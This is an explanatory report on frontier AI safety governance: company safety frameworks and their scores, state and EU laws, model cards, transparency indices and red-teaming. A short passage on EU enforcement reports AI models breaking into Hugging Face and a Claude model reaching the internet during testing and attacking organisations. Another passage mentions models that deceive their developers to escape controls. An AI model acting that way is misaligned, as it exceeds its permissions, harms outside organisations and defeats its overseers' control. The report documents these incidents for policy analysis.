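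### How strong are the twelve frameworks?

The figure of twelve depends on what counts as a framework. In December 2025, METR checked the twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but nine set capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing in ways that bring out a model's full abilities. Only six had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework mostly covers different harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. It sets aside the risk of AI systems acting on their own because Cohere considers research on that risk too immature.

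*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured quality in more detail, scoring each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria. These covered how the company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them, and who is responsible. Researchers at SaferAI drew the criteria from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and deliberately set them above current practice in AI.

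Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, followed by G42 (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and NVIDIA (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish, were well ahead, but publishing early did not guarantee a good score. Google DeepMind published third and ranked fifth, and Magic published fourth and ranked tenth.

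The table applies several reference rules to these scores. The assumption, as in the emissions example, is that companies below the requirement rise exactly to it and the others do not change.

| Rule | Required score | Companies below it | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 19.1% | 7 | 22.1% |
| Average of the best five | 26.4% | 10 | 27.6% |
| Single best company | 34% | 11 | 34% |
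| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 12 | 54% |

Requiring every company to match the average score would barely change anything. Requiring them to match the average of the top five would require more, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI raise that average. Without them, the top five of the remaining ten companies would average 20.2 percent. Matching the composite of best practices would require even Anthropic to improve its score by more than half.

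The composite is easier to reach in some areas than in others. For governance, the composite is 75 percent, while the median company scores 20 percent. Many of the missing governance practices are ordinary, such as giving a senior executive responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion, but the median was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Neither practice requires a scientific advance, so these companies would find it hard to argue that they are infeasible. The composite for risk analysis is only 39 percent, probably because developers are still working out how to do it.

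Even the composite has large gaps, because it includes only what at least one company has promised. No company scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed, so a rule based on the best existing practice would require almost nothing in that area.

Like other grades based on published documents, these scores measure promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Rankings also change with the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so others can check them. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it had before February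 2026.

### Restricting who can use a model

A newer practice limits who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included a small version of this. Scientists sometimes have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers would block, so the company let certain organisations apply for exemptions. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its rules in the past, and it monitored them afterwards.

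Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for a model skilled at hacking, extended this approach from exemptions to a whole model. Such a restriction is meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers have the same tool. The developer gives up sales while it lasts, which a company with other popular products can afford more easily than one trying to catch up. The benefit also depends heavily on competitors, because attackers would no longer need the restricted model if another developer released one of similar ability to everyone or published its weights.

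Other companies could follow using the kind of policy they already have. Ten of the twelve frameworks METR examined already named cyberattacks as a risk, and Google DeepMind had listed managing access as a possible safeguard in 2024. But the companies have not agreed on the point at which a model becomes too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that this point will be hard to identify, even for a company that is looking for it.

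## What did legislators take from company practice, and what did they leave out?

Legislators took the company practice of publishing a safety framework and made it compulsory. They mostly left out measures that went further. No state has required developers to be able to shut a model down, and California and New York both considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement.

California's SB 53 made publishing a framework a legal duty in 2025, two years after one company chose to do it. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes this as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. It adds that reporting had to become mandatory because not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough.

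### Nine sets of rules

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI: six state bills, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also cover security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

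CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This pattern rests on few cases. By July 2026, three of the six state bills had become law, one had failed and two were pending. Some overlap with industry practice was inevitable, since a company wrote one of the nine texts and companies probably helped negotiate another. Illinois's law is a partial exception to the pattern because it includes an audit requirement that industry had resisted elsewhere.

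Many of the same people worked on several of these texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's first bill and then chaired a working group on the European code. CSIS therefore thinks the rules developed in parallel and doubts that Europe exported its approach. But once California had settled on SB 53, New York and Massachusetts quickly changed their bills to resemble it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect". A draft federal bill from June 2026 has the same core as SB 53 and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

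### The bill that failed

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. From 2026, it also required them to hire an independent auditor every year. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

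The bill also told courts to compare companies when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court could ask whether the developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. As with custom in negligence law, the answer would be relevant but not conclusive. If one company improved its testing, its rivals would have looked more careless even if they had changed nothing. SB 53 does not include this comparison.

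Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, and did not mention the shutdown or audit requirements.

Governor Newsom's objection to size thresholds explains little about his veto of SB 1047, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He may have worried less about which companies a law covered when it required less of them.

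### What became law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memo, she criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed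 the amendments in March 2026, bringing most of the act into line with California's law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those in the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it also requires yearly outside audits. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that the audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law.

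| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Framework, compliance with it, reports on models and incidents | $1 million per violation | In force |
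| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Almost the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million per violation | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Almost the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Models above 10^25 operations, or ones that regulators designate | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of yearly sales | Enforceable since August 2026 |

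The American laws may apply to few companies. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between the European and American thresholds. Such estimates can be wrong, and SB 53 also covers a company that has started training a large enough model but not released it. If the estimates are roughly right, SB 53 requires fewer companies to publish a framework than the twelve that had already published one voluntarily.

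The penalties differ even more. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual sales spends $500 million on computing to train a model, then breaks the rules for the first time. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. None of the three state laws allows more than $1 million for a first violation. The EU could fine the company up to $300 million.

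New York may still go further than California. The amended act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The FTC later used the department's cybersecurity requirements as a model.

### The first test of the European rules

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still comply with the AI Act.

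The first enforcement cases may concern what happens before a model's release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

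It is unclear whether the act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned the act's reach in October.

California's law is clearer in requiring a large developer's framework to cover risks from models it uses internally, including a model that gets around the company's oversight. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. A company that loses control of a model generally has to tell the state only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe, such as $1 billion in property damage. It must also report a model that deceives the company to escape its controls, if this materially increases the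 risk of a catastrophe. A break-in at another company might not have to be reported.

### The shutdown requirement and the outside audit

SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. A company would not have had to recall weights that others had already downloaded.

Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement in two steps. In July 2025, SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had removed the disclosure requirement too. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

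SB 53 did not originally require audits. In July 2025 the committee added yearly audits, but set them to start in 2030 because critics had said that the auditing field was immature and lacked agreed standards. The committee expected the deadline to encourage more auditors to enter the market. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. SB 53 now requires a developer only to explain its approach to using outside assessors and how far they were involved in assessing each model.

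Other parts of SB 53 also became weaker between July and September.

| Subject | July 2025, with the committee's changes | As enacted in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Must disclose | Not mentioned |
| Theft of a model's weights | Must report | Must report if it causes death or injury |
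| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state confidentially |

The $100 million figure matched one in Anthropic's proposal for legislators, which the committee cited. The final text was stronger in at least one respect, explicitly requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks as well as publish and implement them.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make such audits compulsory. Its auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

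### Missing demonstrations or lobbying?

The failures could mean that legislators hesitated to require what nobody had shown to be feasible. This fits part of the record. Twelve companies had published frameworks, and all three state laws require one. The committee chose 2030 because no standardised outside audit existed.

But a lack of demonstrations cannot explain several other changes. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final cap is $1 million, although nobody needs to demonstrate that a larger fine is feasible. RAISE also lost its whistleblower protections, which California had included in SB 53, and its ban on releasing high-risk models, which was similar to a promise the Seoul signatories had made. Legislators also deleted the audit requirement from SB 53, even though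 it had allowed more than four years for audits to become practical.

Audits in Illinois start two years earlier than the date California rejected, and Illinois's governor signed the law only about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. The auditing field had little time to mature in between, but the opposition may have changed more. NYU Stern reports that Illinois legislators faced a fierce technology lobby that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. This suggests that the leading developers' position mattered more than the state of the auditing market. But the two states also differ in other ways. California's politicians have more reason to avoid upsetting AI companies, because 32 of the world's 50 leading ones were in the state, according to Newsom's veto message.

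Lobbying is also at most a partial explanation. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but only SB 1047 failed. The industry was also divided over SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters.

The two explanations probably work together. If companies already follow a practice, a law requiring it changes little for them, so fewer have reason to oppose it, and those that do have a weaker case. If no company follows it, opponents can call it untested, and no company stands to gain from imposing it on competitors. Demonstrations seem to help partly by changing who objects and how convincing their objections sound. Demonstrations are less useful for setting fines or protecting whistleblowers, where feasibility was never the main obstacle.

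### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, applying safeguards and securing unreleased weights. The law does not specify how safe a model must be, but the company must do what it wrote. If it fails, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

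Legislation can raise the standard by making companies' promises more reliable. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised mainly risked bad publicity. Now, if it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". As a practice becomes a de facto standard, a company without it may therefore have to address the gap in writing, which is close to a legal duty to explain the omission.

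But the same design can keep the standard from rising. One company's improvement is not an industry consensus, so it puts no legal pressure on the others until many have copied it. SB 1047 would have let a court compare the others with the leader immediately. A company can also lower its own standard without the state's approval. If it has promised six weeks of outside testing for every model and its next model is running late, it can change the promise to two weeks, publish its reasons and release the model on time.

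The penalty may not deter a large company from breaking its promise, since a company with $10 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because it enforces only what they have written.

### Requiring the state of the art

The EU code asks companies to keep up with the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice is roughly what developers accept as the best available methods. A company could therefore match all its competitors and still fall short. Learned Hand similarly thought that a whole industry might lag behind.

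The European definition could raise the standard faster than SB 53 because a new method can count toward the standard before most companies have adopted it. For example, Anthropic has published a much cheaper design for the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Under SB 53, other companies could wait for a consensus to form, but European regulators could immediately ask them why they weren't using it or something equally good.

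How well this works will depend on the regulators. A company first judges for itself what the state of the art requires, and the Commission can challenge that judgement only if it knows that something better exists. If the leading companies stop publishing their methods, public knowledge could fall behind the actual state of the art.

The code also reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed. According to CSIS, a developer normally needs outside evaluators but can do without them for such a model. This saves effort when a company releases a smaller or slightly modified version of an existing model. It also rewards the company for assessing the first model thoroughly, since that assessment can reduce its duties for later ones.

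The exemption carries two risks. First, if researchers find a better way to detect a dangerous ability in 2027, a company might not use it on a new model that resembles one it assessed in 2026 and judged safe. Second, small differences add up. If each of ten successive models were 3 percent more capable than the last, the tenth would be 34 percent more capable than the original, even though each looked similar to its predecessor. It therefore matters that companies compare new models with one that has had a full assessment. The exemption should matter less for the most capable new models, because they are the least likely to resemble anything already assessed.

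A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. This exception is reasonable in a young field, but it could help keep the field small, since evaluators have less reason to hire and train people if companies can proceed without them. California's committee had hoped that a firm deadline would help the field grow.

### One document for the law and another for the company

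In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document describing what it thinks developers should do, even where that goes beyond the law.

This separation lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty for missing them. If every promise were legally binding, its lawyers would probably remove the most demanding ones. But the separation may also stop the legal minimum from rising with the company's best practice. If Anthropic added a stricter test to its voluntary policy, California could not necessarily enforce it, and a competitor could point out that even Anthropic was not legally bound by it.

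The separation also makes it easier for a company to loosen its voluntary commitments. SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to the framework it publishes under the law, but this requirement may not cover a separate policy. Anthropic may therefore have had no duty to justify the changes to the state when it loosened parts of its voluntary policy in February 2026, although it did publish its reasons. SB 53 still prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so a company that stopped following its voluntary policy could not safely keep claiming to follow it.

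## Why did model cards spread while their content stayed uneven?

A model card reports the uses, limits and test results of a single model, unlike a safety framework, which isn't specific to one model. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Researchers proposed model cards five years before the first frontier safety framework appeared, and developers have since written them for tens of thousands of models. But most cards leave out test results and limitations. Frontier developers write much longer cards but have sometimes published them late or not at all.

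### A two-page form with nine sections

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because organisations were using AI models in hiring, medicine and policing without knowing where the models failed. People discovered the errors only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

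The proposed remedy was a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues particularly wanted separate results for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, a model that is right 98 percent of the time for 900 people and 68 percent of the time for another 100 has an overall accuracy of 95 percent, which hides how often it fails the smaller group.

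"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two cards by its authors, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Eight of the nine authors gave Google email addresses, so the idea came largely from inside a leading developer.

Publishing a model card required little that a company would refuse to do. Developers could adapt the sections, keep proprietary training methods private, and give a minimal summary of their training data if they couldn't describe it in full. This flexibility probably helped model cards spread, but it also meant that almost any document could count as one.

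### What 32,111 cards contained

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, issued guidelines for model cards and built a tool for writing the cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

The cards were much less complete than this suggests. The table shows how many included each section.

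| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures probably make the cards look better than they are, because Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect each section and did not grade its content. The limitations and evaluation sections were also becoming less common over time. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) analysed another collection of cards and found that safety, ethics and performance information contributed almost nothing to their completeness.

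Developers can fill in the training section from memory, but the evaluation section may require new tests, and the limitations section requires them to admit the model's weaknesses. Effort matters a lot, as the environmental section shows. Of the 639 cards with that section, 542 got it automatically from software the developer had used to build the model. Without that software, about 0.3 percent of cards would have had the section.

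Developers might put more effort into model cards if good cards attracted users, so Liang and colleagues tested whether they do. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

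Downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5) for the second batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the comparison group. They rose by 2.2 percent for the first batch of 26, against 2.4 percent in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch, but the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload and should have affected the comparison group too. It is therefore uncertain whether writing a good card increases downloads. The experiment does show that describing a model takes little time, though 40 minutes would not cover much testing.

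### From two pages to 30,000 words

Mitchell and colleagues had mainly wanted model cards to help people decide whether a model suited their needs, but frontier developers began using them to help the public judge whether a model was safe to release as well. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, the reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as limitations, bias and adversarial testing results.

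Model cards have grown much longer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examines 22 recent model and system cards containing about 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 160 times the length of the average card on Hugging Face in 2022. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take about two hours.

Some of this length comes from substantive safety reporting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports tests of whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, hack into systems or speed up AI research. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity testing. A company that wanted only to advertise its model would have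 left that out. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol covers similar dangers and the company's internal use of the models, according to the section-by-section account in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Other cards are harder to use. In December 2025 OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The update describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in two earlier cards, so a reader may need all three. xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6. Campsie and colleagues also found that companies run different tests, or run the same test under different conditions. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that standard cards would let people compare models, but frontier models remain difficult to compare.

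### Three years of transparency scores

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began the most sustained attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. Many of the indicators cover information that a model card usually contains, but others go well beyond it.

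| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | All 14 submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 submitted reports; researchers searched for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition used the same indicators as the first, but the researchers asked companies to report on themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the process. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them. The improvement was real, since the information became public, but much of it happened because the researchers asked for the information.

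The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Some also became stricter. A company used to be able to earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. The mix of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time.

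Two other findings are better evidence of a decline because they do not depend on the scoring. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

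Higher scores were feasible. In 2024, 96 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company, and in 2025 IBM scored 95 by itself. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the companies ranked second and third, so developers of popular chatbots may not see IBM as a rival they need to match.

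### The missing cards of spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while promoting it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI pointed out that anyone could use the model for free.

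Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called such failures particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to publish these reports. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety later.

On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, also without a card. Its spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), which described such reports as fairly standard among AI labs. In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released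 two stronger models with the *o3 and o4 mini system card*, so it could clearly still produce one.

Google called its model experimental, and OpenAI said its model was not at the frontier. Both were claiming an exception, and neither argued that cards were unnecessary, so the dispute was over which releases needed one. Publishing a card was already a de facto standard in the sense that a firm had to explain why it lacked one.

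The pressure had some effect on Google. On 16 April it published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), promising a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked details of red-teaming. He could not tell whether Google had failed to finish its tests or was withholding the results. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

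According to PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers to the card on 28 April but did not name them. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the model became available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter from PauseAI that accused Google of breaking promises it had made at Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was meeting its commitments and that testers had included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Google also said that the institute had received the model only after its release.

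OpenAI conceded less. In May it was still defending its decision to release GPT-4.1 without a card, on the grounds that the model did not introduce "new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that OpenAI also opened a website that month with a selection of its safety test results, including results for GPT-4.1. The website gave critics some of the information that a card would have contained, but OpenAI had still not published a card.

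California's SB 53 now supports part of this expectation by requiring large developers to report on a new model's risks by the time they release it. A three-week delay could be a violation, though a company might argue that a free preview is not a release. The law may apply to very few models, so most system cards are probably still voluntary.

### Easy to find, hard to judge

A reporter can find out in a minute whether a model has a card. To judge the card, the reporter has to read it, know which tests the company should have run and work out whether the results are believable. Wan and colleagues needed a year to assess 13 companies. Critics can therefore get a company to publish a card much more easily than they can get it to publish a good one, and a company can satisfy many of them with a short card.

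Even an expert who reads the whole card may be unable to check its claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones.

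Developers can leave things out because model cards are hard to check, but small developers and large companies tend to leave out different things. On Hugging Face, developers usually described how they had trained a model but left out the evaluation. The large companies in the Transparency Index publish many test results but little about training data or computing power. This is probably because small developers lack the time to run tests, while large companies have the results but regard their training methods as commercial secrets. A single template is therefore unlikely to fix both problems. Automatic testing tools might help small developers, but would not lead large companies to reveal their data.

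Defenders of model cards can reply that even a thin card is useful because it makes omissions visible. Google's six-page card supports this. Once the card existed, Bankston could name what was missing, and within two weeks Google had at least acknowledged its outside testers. Liang and colleagues could count missing sections only because the cards followed a common outline.

But a thin card probably improves only if it has critical readers and a company that cares what they think. Thousands of developers on Hugging Face left out the limitations section, and the share who included it kept falling. The 100 most downloaded models, whose cards presumably had more readers, were more than twice as likely to have one. A missing test is also harder to notice in 30,700 words than in six pages.

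Model cards are still spreading to new kinds of AI. In November 2026 OpenAI published one, with test results, for a model that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), online platforms had relied on a few such tools without published evidence of how well they worked, and the tools' makers had been reluctant to be the first to publish any. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote the paper. A platform choosing between these tools can now ask the other makers for the same figures.

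## Has testing by red teams and outsiders become an expected practice?

Customers, journalists and legislators now expect a leading AI developer to red-team a model before releasing it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Many of them also expect the developer to let outsiders try. Independent audits of the companies themselves are still rare, although six companies promised in September 2026 to have them.

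### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from American military exercises during the Cold War, in which the red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea. A company pays people to break into its systems with the methods a criminal would use, then fixes the weaknesses they find. The testers usually have a definite goal, such as reaching a customer database, so it is easy to tell whether they succeeded.

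Attacks on language models are harder to judge because the harm depends on what the model writes and what someone does with it. In a study published in 2022, researchers at DeepMind had one language model write questions meant to provoke another, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. In another study published that year, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack models in conversation and released 38,961 of their attempts. Larger models trained on human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, but the other types of model showed no such trend.

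OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, made the practice much better known. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk. The evaluators who later became METR checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and in preliminary tests it could not. But they were unable to train the model further for the task and did not have the version OpenAI eventually released. Other developers could copy the exercise, including the limits OpenAI had set on it.

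### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, the first of which was red-teaming. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, drawing on independent experts. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and harms to society such as discrimination. They also promised to publish their procedures. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

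The July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything already released. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore have released its best model yet without any obligation to red-team it. The September version fixed this for the new signatories by comparing each model with the same company's previous best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of a company with an indicator. They initially agreed on 76 percent, and the vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

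OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. This does not show that membership or the commitments made them more careful, because they are large developers with more safety work to report, and there are no scores from before July 2023 to compare with.

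Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent. Many got those points automatically because they make no such models, but the eight that do still averaged 84 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies on zero. (One passage in the study gives 22.9 percent, but the average could not exceed 21 percent if eleven companies scored zero and nobody earned more than two of the three points.)

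A low security score may mean only that a company keeps its defences private, which can be sensible. But for each of the three security points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so some disclosure is feasible. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the second-worst result, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward attracts few reports if nobody knows about it.

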